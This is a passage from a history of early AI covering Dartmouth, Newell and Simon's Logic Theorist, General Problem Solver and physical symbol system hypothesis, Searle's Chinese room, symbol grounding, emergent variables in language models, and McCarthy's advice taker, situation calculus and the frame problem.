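By the fiftieth anniversary, the name had many supporters. The Pentagon's research agency gave $200,000 to the anniversary conference, according to The Dartmouth's *AI conference returns to college after 50 yrs* (2006). That was about 27 times the original grant, not adjusted for inflation. Retellings have also centered on McCarthy. Hertog, in the college's alumni magazine, quotes him as hoping to have a machine nearly ready to program by the summer of 1956, but the sentence comes from Minsky's part of the proposal.

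For the seventieth anniversary, Dartmouth held a three-day conference, "What Must Remain Human?", in October 2026, again with Rockefeller money. The college announced that the 1956 project had "launched the field" and that the term "artificial intelligence" was coined in Hanover, where the college is. According to McCarthy, the proposal was written in August 1955, when he was spending the summer at IBM in Poughkeepsie, New York.

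The organisers of Dartmouth's AI at 70 conference asked where AI should never replace human judgement and who is accountable when it fails. The 1955 proposal addresses neither question, but Wiener wrote about both. Dartmouth's *Short Takes From the AI at 70 Conference* (2026) reports that Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, said in a session on security that the American military's answer to the second question is that "there is a commander who is accountable".

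## Newell and Simon: thinking as the manipulation of symbols

The Logic Theorist, the program Newell and Simon took to Dartmouth in 1956, could already prove theorems. They had written it with Cliff Shaw, a programmer at the RAND Corporation. Over the next twenty years Newell and Simon built a theory of the mind on this program and its successors. They held that people solve problems by manipulating symbols, and in 1976 they extended the claim to anything with general intelligence.

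### The Logic Theorist

The theorems came from *Principia Mathematica*, in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell set out to derive mathematics from a few axioms of logic. The theorems in its second chapter concern statements joined by "not", "or" and "implies". The program had the axioms and four rules for deriving new expressions from old ones. *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving* (Newell, Shaw and Simon, 1958) compares the program to a chess player, who knows which moves are legal but still has to find a good one.

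The Logic Theorist worked backwards from the theorem it had to prove. Its attempt at "p implies p" ran as follows.

| Method | What the program does | Result for "p implies p" |
|---|---|---|
| Substitution | Looks for a known theorem that becomes the goal when other expressions replace its letters | Finds nothing similar enough |
| Detachment | Looks for a known theorem "A implies the goal", then tries to prove A | Finds "p implies (p implies p)", so it must prove p, which is impossible because p can be any statement, true or false |
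| Chaining | Looks for a known theorem "p implies B", then tries to prove "B implies p" | Finds "p implies (p or p)"; the missing step, "(p or p) implies p", is an axiom |

Newell and his colleagues gave the program the chapter's first 52 theorems in order and let it use each theorem it proved in later proofs. It proved 38 of them. About half took less than a minute each, and a few took between 15 and 45 minutes. When they erased the proved theorems from its memory and asked it to prove Theorem 2.12, which it had earlier proved in about ten seconds, it failed. When they gave it one useful earlier theorem as a hint, it succeeded in 15 minutes. But extra theorems could slow it down. It took 45 minutes to prove Theorem 2.48 with all the earlier theorems in memory, because it explored so many dead ends, and about 15 minutes with only the axioms and one other theorem.

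According to History of Information's *Newell, Simon & Shaw Develop the First Artificial Intelligence Program*, the program found a new and better proof of Theorem 2.85. Gigerenzer and Goldstein recount in *Herbert Simon on mind as computer* that Newell and Simon named the program as co-author of a paper they sent to the *Journal of Symbolic Logic*, which rejected the paper.

Newell and colleagues estimated that an exhaustive search would need hundreds or even thousands of years to prove theorems that the Logic Theorist proved in minutes. This comparison made the program look better than it was, because anyone can check a theorem of this simple logic by working through every combination of true and false. Theorem 2.85 has three letters, so there are only eight combinations. In 1958 the logician Hao Wang wrote a program that used a systematic method to prove all of the book's theorems of this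 kind, more than 200, in a few minutes of computing.

Newell and Simon could reply that they wanted to know how people find proofs, and people do not use Wang's method. Wang's approach also becomes less useful outside this small part of logic. Turing had proved in 1936 that no method can decide every question in the richer logic that mathematics needs. A complete method exists for chess, but it takes far too long.

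### Why search needs rules of thumb

Suppose a problem takes six steps to solve and offers ten choices at each step. There are then 10⁶ = 1,000,000 paths to examine. If a rule of thumb picks out the two most promising choices at each step, only 2⁶ = 64 paths remain. With twelve steps, the rule reduces a trillion paths to 4,096. Newell and Simon called such a rule a heuristic, and they called this way of solving problems heuristic search.

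A heuristic can also discard the answer. If only one path is correct, and the rule keeps the correct choice nine times out of ten, the path survives all six steps with a probability of 0.9⁶, or about 53 per cent. The Logic Theorist used a heuristic with this kind of risk. It computed a short description of each theorem, such as how many different letters it contained, and attempted substitution only in theorems whose description matched that of the goal. This left about one theorem in ten to try.

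In *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1976), Newell and Simon explain when heuristics can work. The solutions must not be scattered at random, and the searcher must be able to detect the pattern and use it. A good combination lock doesn't meet these conditions because a wrong combination gives no sign of how close it is to the right one, so intelligence doesn't help in opening it.

They also argue that an intelligent solver needs little search. Chess programs of the time could examine a million branches or more, while grandmasters seldom examined more than a hundred. Newell and Simon attribute the difference largely to memory. A master recognises something like 50,000 patterns of pieces, and each suggests what to do.

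Sometimes a better description of a problem removes the need for search. Thirty-two dominoes can cover a chessboard exactly, but if two diagonally opposite corners are cut off, 31 dominoes cannot cover the remaining 62 squares. Showing this by trying every arrangement would take a long time. It is easier to notice that the missing corners have the same colour, which leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other, while every domino must cover one of each. Newell and Simon admitted that how a machine could discover such a description was "largely unexplored territory".

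### The General Problem Solver

By 1957 Newell, Shaw and Simon had designed a more ambitious program, the General Problem Solver, which kept its method separate from the facts about any particular subject. In this method, called means-ends analysis, the program compares the present situation with the goal, picks a difference, and looks for an action that reduces differences of that kind. If something prevents the action, removing the obstacle becomes a new goal, and the program applies the same method to it.

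Newell and Simon's everyday example is a parent who wants to take a son to nursery school.

| Goal | Difference | Means | Obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get the boy to school | Distance | Drive the car | The car won't start |
| Make the car work | It needs a new battery | A repair shop can fit one | The shop doesn't know about the problem |
| Tell the shop | Lack of communication | Telephone | None |

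The last goal has no obstacle, so the parent can act on it and then work back up the table. The phone call brings the battery, the battery starts the car, and the car gets the boy to school.

The method resembles Wiener's negative feedback, since both act on the gap between the present state and the goal. The same mechanism always corrects the torpedo's gap, which is a quantity, but the parent's gap is a description, and different descriptions need different means, such as a car for distance or a repair shop for a flat battery. The solver must therefore store knowledge of which means reduce which differences.

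People had to supply that knowledge to the General Problem Solver and state the problem in terms the program could use. Newell and Simon wrote in 1976 that how a system could work out a suitable formulation for itself was "still very much on the frontier". Reducing differences can also mislead the solver. In puzzles about ferrying people across a river in a small boat, somebody has to row the boat back, which takes the solver further from the goal. Newell spent much of his later career on the inflexibility of these early programs, according to the National Academy of Sciences' biographical memoir *Allen Newell* (2024). This work led to Soar, a system designed as a general theory of the mind.

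### Comparing programs with people who think aloud

Newell and colleagues proposed that a program can be a psychological theory. On this view, a program describes a thinker as an equation describes an electrical circuit, and its predictions can be wrong. To test a program, researchers record a person thinking aloud while solving a problem. They then run the program on the same problem and compare the recording with a printed trace of the goals the program set and the methods it tried.

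Watson and other behaviourists had rejected reports of what goes on in the mind. Newell and his colleagues answered that saying "now I'll try the other rule" while thinking aloud is behaviour, just as circling an answer on a test is, and not theorising about the mind.

Their evidence in 1958 was loose. Nobody had yet made a detailed comparison, so they pointed to general similarities. Like a person, the Logic Theorist did better when easier problems came first, and a hint could help when it was stuck. It broke problems into smaller ones. It could also become fixed on one approach, and while trying substitution it passed over theorems that would have suited detachment.

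In a 1961 paper on the General Problem Solver, Newell and Simon went step by step through what a student said while transforming one logical expression into another. Much of it matched the program's trace. The student considered the same differences and chose many of the same rules. But at one point he realised he should have applied an earlier rule differently, and went back to correct it. Newell and Simon noted that nothing in the program corresponded to this.

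The matches are good evidence that people sometimes use means-ends analysis. They are weaker evidence for the program as a whole because, as Newell and Simon say, many of its basic mechanisms came from studying such records. A fairer test would use new people and new kinds of problem. These records also leave out whatever people do too quickly to put into words, such as recognising a face.

### Bounded rationality

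Simon had reached the idea of limited search before he had a computer. Economists usually assumed that a rational person knows all the options, works out the consequences of each and chooses the best. Simon thought no manager could do this, because people have limited information, time and ability to calculate. He called the kind of reasoning they can do bounded rationality.

In 1955 he described a simpler procedure, which he later named satisficing. A person decides what would be good enough, looks at the options one at a time, and takes the first that meets the standard. In a city with 200 flats to rent, finding the best one means visiting all 200. If one flat in ten is good enough, a satisficer will need about ten visits on average. A tenant can lower the standard after seeing thirty flats without success, or may raise it after finding a good flat on the first day.

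Some economists object that this is ordinary optimising with the cost of search included. On their view, the satisficer stops when another visit would cost more than it is likely to gain. Simon's side can fairly reply that calculating this point takes more information and arithmetic than the original problem, because the tenant would have to know how the quality of the unseen flats varies.

The Logic Theorist searched for proofs in much the same way. It looked at a limited number of possibilities and stopped at the first proof, even if a shorter one existed. In letters to Gigerenzer and Goldstein, Simon said it was no accident that the first people to use computers like this had already been studying how decision makers process information. They argue that the influence ran from the computer to the theory of mind. Simon had written, for example, that because computers carry out one process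 at a time, it was natural to suppose that people do too. He accepted much of their argument but thought it one-sided.

### Four predictions

In November 1957 Simon told the Operations Research Society of America that there were now "machines that think, that learn, and that create". He had written the speech with Newell, and they published it in 1958. They said computers had so far helped mainly with problems that people could state in numbers, such as factory scheduling, but heuristic programs would soon also help with problems of finding words, such as when an executive drafts a sick-leave policy. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints long passages of the speech, including four predictions for the next ten years.

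| Prediction for 1967 | When it came true |
|---|---|
| A computer will be world chess champion | 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, over six games |
| A computer will discover and prove an important new theorem | Arguably 1996, when a program proved the Robbins conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open for about sixty years |
| A computer will write music that critics accept as having considerable aesthetic value | No clear date; in 1997 an audience at the University of Oregon took a piece by David Cope's program for genuine Bach |
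| Most theories in psychology will be programs or qualitative statements about programs | Never in full; psychology came closest from the 1970s |

Deep Blue won by a method that Newell and Simon had thought unpromising. It examined about 200 million positions a second, whereas they wrote in 1976 that experience with large search trees had made brute force look much less attractive. People had posed the Robbins conjecture, so the program only did the proving. AI systems have since proved theorems that are important by any standard, so the prediction about a theorem has come true. The prediction about psychology is hard to judge because "qualitative statements" about programs can cover almost anything. Gigerenzer and Goldstein find that most psychologists accepted the idea of the mind as a computer only after they had computers in their own laboratories.

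In 1998 the philosopher and computer scientist William Rapaport emailed Simon to ask where he had published the chess prediction. In the exchange, Simon added that he regarded all four predictions as "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and would make them again (Rapaport and Simon 1998). That is generous, because although the predictions were right about what computers would be able to do, each set a ten-year limit, which they missed by about thirty years.

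The mathematician Richard Bellman called it irresponsible to use words like "think" and "create" to describe machines without careful definitions. According to Gigerenzer and Goldstein, Simon and Newell replied that the words meant "exactly what they mean when they denote behavior of humans". Searle later criticized this strong commitment.

### The hypothesis of 1976

Newell and Simon stated their general theory in their 1975 Turing Award lecture, published in 1976. They called it the physical symbol system hypothesis: "A physical symbol system has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action."

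Newell and Simon define a symbol as a physical pattern that can be part of a larger structure, which they call an expression. The parts of an expression stand in some physical relation, such as being next to each other. A physical symbol system contains a collection of expressions, along with processes that create, modify, copy and destroy them. Two further definitions connect the expressions to the world and to action:

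- Designation: an expression designates an object if, given the expression, the system can "affect the object itself" or "behave in ways dependent on the object".
- Interpretation: the system can interpret an expression if the expression designates a process and the system, given the expression, can carry out that process.

A delivery robot illustrates these definitions. The expression "room 12" designates a room if it enables the robot to go there, or to act differently depending on what is in the room. "Go to room 12" designates a process, and the robot interprets it by going there. The symbol doesn't need to resemble the room, so "X7" would work as well.

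Newell and Simon add that expressions last until something changes them, that the system can hold an essentially unlimited number of them, and that it can create or modify any expression in any way. They also require an expression for every process the system can carry out. Any such system is a universal machine in Turing's sense, but Turing's tape held only marks. Newell and Simon traced designation to list processing, a programming technique developed in 1956 during attempts to write intelligent programs. A list in the computer's memory could contain the addresses of other lists, so one symbol gave access to another structure.

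Newell and Simon used "general intelligent action" to mean behaviour with the same scope as human action, suited to the system's ends and to the demands of its surroundings. They recognised intelligence by what a system does, as Turing did, but they also made a claim, which he did not, about what must be inside the system.

Newell and Simon claimed that symbol systems are sufficient for general intelligence, meaning that any large enough symbol system can show it with the right organisation. One success would show that some symbol system can do this, but a failure would show much less, because supporters can always say that the system was too small or badly organised. In 1976 the evidence was a growing collection of programs, and Newell and Simon thought only a few of them performed at an expert level.

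Newell and Simon claimed that symbol systems are necessary for general intelligence, meaning that anything with general intelligence will turn out, on analysis, to be a symbol system. A single counterexample would refute this, but to find one, researchers must look inside an intelligent system and show that it contains no symbols. Newell and Simon relied mainly on the success of symbolic models in human psychology. They also cited the lack of any equally precise rival theory, which is weak support because a rival may not have been invented yet.

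Newell and Simon compared their hypothesis to the germ theory of disease, which is valuable even though germs do not cause every disease. The comparison doesn't suit their claim of necessity, that "any system" with general intelligence would prove to be a symbol system, because that claim allows no exceptions.

### Searle's Chinese room

John Searle, a philosopher at Berkeley, published the best-known objection to the claim of sufficiency in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). He had in mind programs that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burnt, and he storms out without paying. When asked whether the man ate it, the program answers no, although the story never mentions whether he did.

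Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself in a locked room. People pass him a story and some questions in Chinese, and he has a book of rules in English for which Chinese characters to send back when he sees certain others. He identifies the characters only by their shapes. With good enough rules, his answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he does not understand a word of the story. He is doing what a computer does when it runs a program, so Searle concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding.

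Defenders of artificial intelligence made several replies, and Searle answered them in the same article.

The systems reply is that the man is only one part of a system, and that the whole system, including the rule book and his notes, understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and work outside the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still would not understand Chinese. This answer is weaker than it looks, because the person who says in English "I don't understand Chinese" may be a different system from the one that answers questions in Chinese, even if both use the same brain. A part can also lack an ability that the whole has, just as a single nerve cell lacks abilities that the brain has.

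According to the robot reply, the computer would understand if it sat inside a robot that could see, walk and pick up hamburgers. Searle says this tacitly concedes that manipulating symbols is not enough. He also thinks the robot would not help, because pictures from its camera would reach the man in the room as more symbols, and he would have no idea where they came from. But he may not need to know. A person's word "hamburger" may be connected to hamburgers by a causal link that the person cannot observe either.

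The brain-simulator reply appeals to a program that reproduces every nerve firing in the brain of a Chinese speaker. Searle replaces the program with a man who opens and closes valves in a huge set of water pipes, with one connection for every synapse. The right pattern of flow produces the right answers, yet Searle says neither the man nor the pipes understand. He thinks the brain's power to cause mental states is what matters, and that copying the pattern of its firings leaves this out, just as simulating a storm makes nobody wet. But he never explains what this power is, so critics can ask why a system with the same pattern should lack it.

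Searle's Chinese room does not refute the 1976 hypothesis as written, because the hypothesis is about intelligent action and Searle grants that the room behaves intelligently, at least in conversation. The argument does challenge the stronger claim in the reply to Bellman, that machines think in the same sense as people. By Newell and Simon's definition, the Chinese character for "hamburger" in the room does not designate hamburgers, because nothing that happens there can affect a hamburger or depend on one. They could therefore accept the robot reply without changing their position, since they had always required a link between symbols and the world.

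### Symbol grounding

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked where that link comes from. He imagined someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese. Each definition would lead to more unknown words, without end. The symbol grounding problem, as Harnad called it, is how symbols can mean something to the system itself, and not just to the people who read its output.

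Harnad proposed combining symbols with learning. A system would first learn to recognise horses and striped things by sight, probably with a neural network. It could then attach the names "horse" and "stripes" to these abilities, and "zebra" could get its meaning from the description "a horse with stripes". Someone who had never seen a zebra could recognise one from this description. Newell and Simon's definition of designation describes the result Harnad wanted, but not how a system would achieve it.

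Language models have reopened the question, because they learn mostly from text, much like the reader of the Chinese dictionary. The title of *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) includes the claim that they "circumvent the symbol grounding problem". This is plausible if models can rely on the links people have already made between words and things. People who wrote about zebras had mostly seen zebras or pictures of them, and the patterns in their writing reflect much of what they learned, so a model can say useful things about zebras without having seen one. Critics can reply that the model's words mean something only because ours do. This objection is weaker against models that also learn from images, or that operate machines and observe what happens.

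### The case from neural networks

Neural networks are the main objection to the claim that symbols are necessary. A network's knowledge is spread across many connection strengths, none of which has to stand for a horse or a rule. Minsky and Papert had shown the limits of the perceptron, a simple early network, but by the mid-1980s researchers could train networks with several layers.

In 1986 the psychologists David Rumelhart and James McClelland trained a neural network to turn English verbs into the past tense. The network stored no rule for adding "-ed", but it learned 420 verbs and handled many regular verbs it had not been trained on. For a while it also made errors that children make, such as "comed" for "came". Steven Pinker and Alan Prince, who defended the rule-based account, pointed out that it made other errors no child makes, such as "membled" for "mailed".

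The slowness of nerve cells was another argument against the idea that the brain manipulates symbols step by step. A nerve cell takes a few thousandths of a second to respond, so when a person recognises something in half a second, there is time for only about a hundred steps in a row. The brain must therefore do a great deal in parallel. Newell and Simon had allowed for this in the eye and ear, but treated problem solving as serial. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus added that experts often see what to do without any search.

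In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn defended the symbolic view against neural networks. They argued that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John, which is easy to explain if thoughts consist of parts that can change places. A network without such parts could have one thought without the other, so it would be a poor model of the mind, while a network with them would only be a way of building a symbol system out of nerve-like units. Much of the recent debate over language models is about which kind of network they are.

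### Symbols inside language models

Many researchers take the success of language models as evidence against Newell and Simon's 1976 hypothesis. According to *Bridging Brains and Machines* (2025), a survey of neuroscience and AI, intelligence came to look more like something that emerges from neural computation than like a physical symbol system. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts Soar, which explicitly stores symbols in its memory and manipulates them, with language models, which represent information as vectors, or long lists of numbers. But it also reports that symbolic representations have emerged inside language models.

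Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied how the open model Llama3-70B works out abstract rules from examples. For example, given "lamp, cup, lamp" followed by "tree, shoe", the next word should be "tree". They found three stages, each carried out by a set of attention heads, the parts of a model that pass information from one word to another. In the early layers, heads turn words into variables according to how the words relate to each other, so "lamp" becomes A and "cup" becomes B. In the middle layers, other heads continue the pattern A, B, A using only the variables. In the late layers, a third set retrieves the word that A currently stands for, "tree".

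In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) asked what makes a network develop variables of this kind. They trained small networks from scratch on two patterns, ABA and ABB. They then replaced a network's internal code for "this word is an A" with its code for "this word is a B" and checked whether the answer changed to the one the other pattern would give. If it did, the network was using the code as a variable.

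The results depended on the variety of the training data. With 200 training examples the answer almost never flipped, and with 100,000 it always did. A network that had seen only 50 different words never flipped, while one that had seen 500 almost always did. Li and Webb also trained networks on words that always filled the same role, so that "lamp" might appear only as an A. These networks answered nearly perfectly on similar problems, yet their answers almost never flipped, because knowing the words was enough. When the roles were reversed, the networks trained this way with a small vocabulary failed.

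The design of the network mattered much less. Li and Webb removed three features that might have favoured symbols, one at a time, and the answers still flipped in about 90 to 100 per cent of cases. Even a multilayer perceptron, a plain network without attention, developed the same signs of variables. These results count against the idea that engineers must build symbols in. Good performance alone can't settle the debate, because some networks solved the task without variables until a problem required them.

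These variables partly meet the definitions of 1976. The retrieval stage comes close to designation, since the code for A gives the network access to whichever word A currently stands for. The code for the pattern also controls what the network does next, which is a little like interpretation. But the networks that Li and Webb trained handle patterns of three words, and nobody has shown that their codes can form arbitrarily long expressions or last until something changes them. Newell and Simon wanted these properties because they let a system combine a few symbols into endlessly many thoughts.

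The findings support a weaker claim of necessity, that a network which has to apply a rule to unfamiliar cases tends to develop something like variables. They don't support the research plan that Newell and Simon drew from their hypothesis, in which people write the symbols and the rules. In Llama3-70B, training produced them from text that people had already put into symbols.

A language model runs on a digital computer, which is about as clear a case of a physical symbol system as there is. If the model is generally intelligent, the claim of sufficiency is true, but not in the sense Newell and Simon intended. They meant symbols for the things a system reasons about, such as lamps or theorems, while the computer's symbols stand for the model's connection strengths.

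The closest match to Newell and Simon's description may be a model together with the text it writes. A model that solves a problem in steps produces expressions that it can reread and revise. If it writes a program and runs it, it interprets an expression in exactly the sense they meant in 1976. The model acts as the heuristic, picking a few promising continuations from a vast number. The knowledge that guides these choices, however, is stored in its connection strengths, which no expression in the text designates and which the model cannot ordinarily rewrite while it works.

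## McCarthy: common sense written in logic

The Logic Theorist could not read or change the rules of thumb that guided its search, because Newell and Simon had built them into the program. In *Programs with Common Sense*, McCarthy (1959) proposed a program called the advice taker, which would keep its rules of thumb as sentences in the same logical language as its facts. People could then improve its behaviour by telling it things, without knowing much about how it worked. McCarthy said a program has common sense if it automatically deduces a wide enough range of immediate consequences from what people tell it and what it already knows.

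McCarthy's long-term aim was a program that learned from experience as well as people do. Samuel's draughts program already did some learning by adjusting the weight it gave to features of a position. But McCarthy thought no existing program could discover something as abstract as "the opposition", a principle about which player will have to give way. One could generate programs or nerve nets at random and test them, but useful ones are extremely rare, and a small improvement in behaviour seldom corresponds to a small change in the machine. He compared this to altering an animal's blueprints at random, which would usually produce a wart or parts that don't meet. He concluded that a program can learn only the kind of thing that people could tell it.

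This is a good argument against random changes, but neural networks are trained with calculated changes, and they have learned abilities that nobody could have put into words.

### From the desk to the airport

McCarthy illustrated the advice taker with someone sitting at a desk at home who wants to get to the airport. The program starts from sixteen premises.

| Subject | Premises | Number |
|---|---|---|
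| Where things are | I am at the desk; the desk is at home; the car is at home; home is in the county; the airport is in the county | 5 |
| The word "at" | "At" is transitive; a transitive relation that links x to y and y to z also links x to z | 2 |
| Travel | I can walk between two places in a walkable area if I am at the first; I can drive between two places in a drivable area if the car is at the first and I am at the car | 2 |
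| Areas | Home is walkable; the county is drivable | 2 |
| Effect of travel | After going from x to y, I am at y | 1 |
| Goal | I want to be at the airport | 1 |
| Planning | An action that I can do, and that leads to a result, can achieve that result; two such actions can follow one another; if a plan leads from here to something I want, do its first step | 3 |

McCarthy wrote these in logical notation, in which `at(car,home)` stands for "the car is at home". A rule such as the one for driving has its conditions to the left of an arrow and its conclusion to the right. The program then deduces eight sentences:

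1. If I am at the desk, I can walk to the car.
2. If I am at the car, I can drive from home to the airport.
3. Once I have walked to the car, I am at the car.
4. Once I have driven to the airport, I am at the airport.
5. From the desk, walking can get me to the car.
6. From the car, driving can get me to the airport.
7. From the desk, walking to the car and then driving can get me to the airport.
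8. Do this: walk to the car.

The eighth sentence is a command, so the program carries it out.

The program also has to find the sixteen premises among everything else it knows. McCarthy suggested filing facts under topics and searching from the particular to the general. The program might find nothing under "I want to be at the airport," but it would find the travel rules under "I want to be somewhere" and the planning rules under "I want something." He left the details for another paper.

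### Bar-Hillel's objection

McCarthy presented the advice taker in December 1958 at the National Physical Laboratory in Teddington, where Turing had worked. In *Discussion of the Paper*, the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel said the paper belonged in the "Journal of Half-Baked Ideas", which a colleague had recently proposed founding.

Bar-Hillel first attacked the premise that "at" is transitive. If "at" means something like "next to", then everything would be next to everything else. McCarthy replied that he meant only the relation between a place and a larger place containing it. In any case, none of the eight steps in his deduction uses the premise.

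Bar-Hillel also denied that "walk to your car" follows from the premises in any serious sense. He pointed out that a taxi might be cheaper, the traveller might cancel the flight, and the example leaves out the time. McCarthy answered that the logic was meant to be faultless but the premises could not be guaranteed, and that he had chosen a simple case to study the reasoning. The last premise is the weak one, because it makes the program act on any plan that works. If its memory also held facts about taxis, the program would conclude that it should both walk to the car and ring for a taxi.

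Bar-Hillel's main objection was that a machine might hold millions of facts, and he did not believe any program could pick out those that matter to a given problem. McCarthy replied that the machine should store general rules. If a county has 100 known places, there are 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 pairs, and nobody remembers a separate sentence for each saying that one can drive between them. That is a good reason for the travel rules, but it does not explain how the machine would find the facts it needs. Under McCarthy's filing scheme, news of a strike by airport staff might be stored under "strikes", where a program planning a drive would never look.

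Oliver Selfridge, a pioneer of machine pattern recognition, criticised McCarthy for taking deductive logic for granted. He thought a mind had to build that logic for itself.

### Facts apart from their use

The advice taker depends on the philosophical commitment that knowledge can be written as sentences that aren't tied to a particular use. McCarthy defended this by comparing statements with instructions. The instruction "Turn left at the church" is useful for one journey, while the statement "The bridge is closed" can help someone plan a route, explain why a parcel is late or decide where to rent a flat. Statements also combine with what the listener already knows, and their order matters less, so a teacher can add afterthoughts. McCarthy granted that a machine carries out instructions faster and needs no previous knowledge to follow them.

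Ten years later, McCarthy and the British computer scientist Patrick Hayes developed the idea in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence* (1969). They divided intelligence into an epistemological part, which represents the world so that solutions follow from the facts, and a heuristic part, which finds the solutions. McCarthy returned to this division in *Epistemological Problems of Artificial Intelligence* (1977). In the 1969 paper, they admitted that people might only think they use facts, and that something could be intelligent without being organised this way. They called machines that manipulate facts "the best bet", so the commitment is closer to a conjecture than an assumption.

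They also separated three standards for a representation:

- It is metaphysically adequate if the world could have that form. A description of a gas as a vast number of moving particles meets this standard.
- It is epistemologically adequate if a person or machine can use it to express the facts they actually have. Nobody knows where each particle is, but people do know the pressure and temperature.
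- It is heuristically adequate if it can also express the reasoning that solves the problem.

A list of particles might describe a universe in which John is at home, but it cannot express "John is at home". Ordinary language can express that, but McCarthy and Hayes conceded that it cannot express what people know about recognising a particular face.

They used these standards to reject the proposal that intelligence is the ability to predict how a sequence will continue. Someone watching football may predict that a tired team will start to fumble, but does not predict each change of light and shadow. A machine predicting raw experience would first have to work out how to describe it, which they thought was harder than predicting it. Language models have since learned a great deal by predicting sequences, but mostly sequences of text, in which people had already described their experience.

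McCarthy and Hayes considered evolving programs in a demanding environment as a way to get artificial intelligence without understanding it. They thought this might succeed but would be dangerous, because a designer who did not understand the program's intelligence might lose control of it.

### Situations, actions and results

McCarthy's 1959 sentences don't include the time at which they hold, so "I am at the desk" stays in the advice taker's memory after the person has walked to the car. The 1969 notation, known as the situation calculus, adds this information. A situation is the complete state of the universe at an instant. Nobody can describe one completely, so a program has only some facts about it. A fact that can change between situations, such as where someone is, is called a fluent. The expression *result(p, a, s)* stands for the situation that follows when person *p* does action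 *a* in situation *s*.

In McCarthy and Hayes's example, if a person in situation *s* is at a safe and has a key that fits it, then the safe is open in the situation *result(person, open the safe with the key, s)*. Because the result is itself a situation, a program can apply another action to it and reason about a whole plan before acting.

Anyone can physically make the dial movements that open a combination safe, but a person who doesn't know the combination cannot open it. McCarthy and Hayes therefore distinguish the combination from the person's idea of it. A person can always carry out the plan "dial my idea of the combination", but it works only if that idea matches the combination.

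### The frame problem

McCarthy and Hayes tried to prove that someone can get into conversation with another person by looking up that person's number in the telephone book and dialling it. The proof failed because nothing in the premises implied that the caller still has a telephone after consulting the book, or that the other person is still at home. They could add premises stating these facts, but they would need similar ones for every action and every fact that the action leaves unchanged.

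Twenty actions and 50 facts form 1,000 pairs of an action and a fact. If each action changes two facts, it takes 40 sentences to describe what changes and 960 to describe what does not. Adding one more fact can require another 20 sentences. McCarthy and Hayes called this the frame problem.

One of their suggestions was to borrow from programming, where an instruction that changes one item in memory leaves the rest alone. STRIPS, a planning program that researchers at the Stanford Research Institute wrote soon afterwards, worked this way. Each action had a list of facts to add and a list to delete, and all other facts stayed the same. This works well as long as only the program's own actions change the world.

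### Withdrawing conclusions

The telephone example also had too many possible exceptions to list. The page might be missing, the caller might be blind, or the telephone system might have broken down. McCarthy and Hayes therefore proposed a rule that uses the word "normally". If dialling the number normally leads to a conversation, and nothing the program knows contradicts this, then dialling it will probably lead to one.

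Ordinary logic has no such rule. Adding premises to a valid argument never makes it invalid, a property logicians call monotonicity. Everyday reasoning is non-monotonic. A caller who expects an answer, for example, will stop expecting one on learning that the phone lines are down.

In the late 1970s McCarthy developed a more exact method called circumscription, in which the program assumes that the only exceptions are those its facts require. A puzzle about ferrying people across a river, for example, doesn't rule out a nearby bridge. Because nothing in the puzzle requires a bridge, the program can conclude that there isn't one. If someone later mentions a bridge, the program withdraws that conclusion.

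Circumscription seemed to solve the frame problem too. One sentence could replace the 960, stating that every fact stays the same after an action unless the action is an exception for that fact. The program would then assume as few exceptions as possible.

In 1986 Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott of Yale University found that this fails in a simple story, now known as the Yale shooting problem. Fred is alive and a gun is unloaded. Someone loads the gun, waits, and shoots at Fred. A shot from a loaded gun kills him. Two versions of the story fit these facts.

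| | After loading | After waiting | After shooting | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended story | gun loaded, Fred alive | gun loaded, Fred alive | Fred dead | The gun changes at the loading; Fred changes at the shot |
| Unintended story | gun loaded, Fred alive | gun unloaded, Fred alive | Fred alive | The gun changes at the loading; the gun changes during the wait |

Each version has two exceptions, and neither set of exceptions includes the other, so circumscription does not favour either version. It implies only that either Fred died or the gun somehow became unloaded. In 1987 McDermott, until then a leading advocate of logic in AI, publicly gave up much of that programme.

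Logicians tried several repairs. One was to prefer the version of events in which exceptions come as late as possible. This gives the right answer for Fred but fails for someone who parks a car overnight and finds it gone in the morning, because it implies that the thief came at the last possible moment. Other logicians minimised causes instead of exceptions, reasoning that waiting does not cause a gun to unload.

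In 1991 the Canadian logician Raymond Reiter found a solution for a large class of cases that uses only ordinary logic. For each fact he wrote one rule giving all the ways it can become true or false:

- The gun is loaded after an action exactly when the action was loading it, or it was loaded before and the action was not unloading it.
- Fred is alive after an action exactly when he was alive before and the action was not a shot from a loaded gun.

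The gun is loaded after the first action. Waiting does not unload it, so it is still loaded when it is fired, and Fred dies. With 50 facts and 20 actions, Reiter's method needs about 70 rules, one for each fact and one for each action's preconditions.

The drawback is that the list of causes must be complete. If a friend can secretly empty the gun, somebody has to rewrite the first rule.

### Which facts matter

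Philosophers meanwhile gave the term "frame problem" a wider meaning. In a 1984 essay, Dennett imagined a robot whose spare battery is on a wagon in a room with a time bomb. The robot pulls the wagon out, but the bomb is on the wagon too. Its designers build a second robot that checks the side effects of its actions. The bomb explodes just after this robot has proved that moving the wagon will not change the colour of the walls. A third robot can tell relevant effects from irrelevant ones, but the bomb explodes while it is listing thousands of things to ignore.

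Reiter's rules would not help the third robot. They state briefly what an action changes, but a program with millions of such rules still has to decide which ones to consult. Bar-Hillel raised this objection in 1958. Hayes complained that philosophers had confused the problem of choosing rules with the frame problem, the technical problem that he and McCarthy had named.

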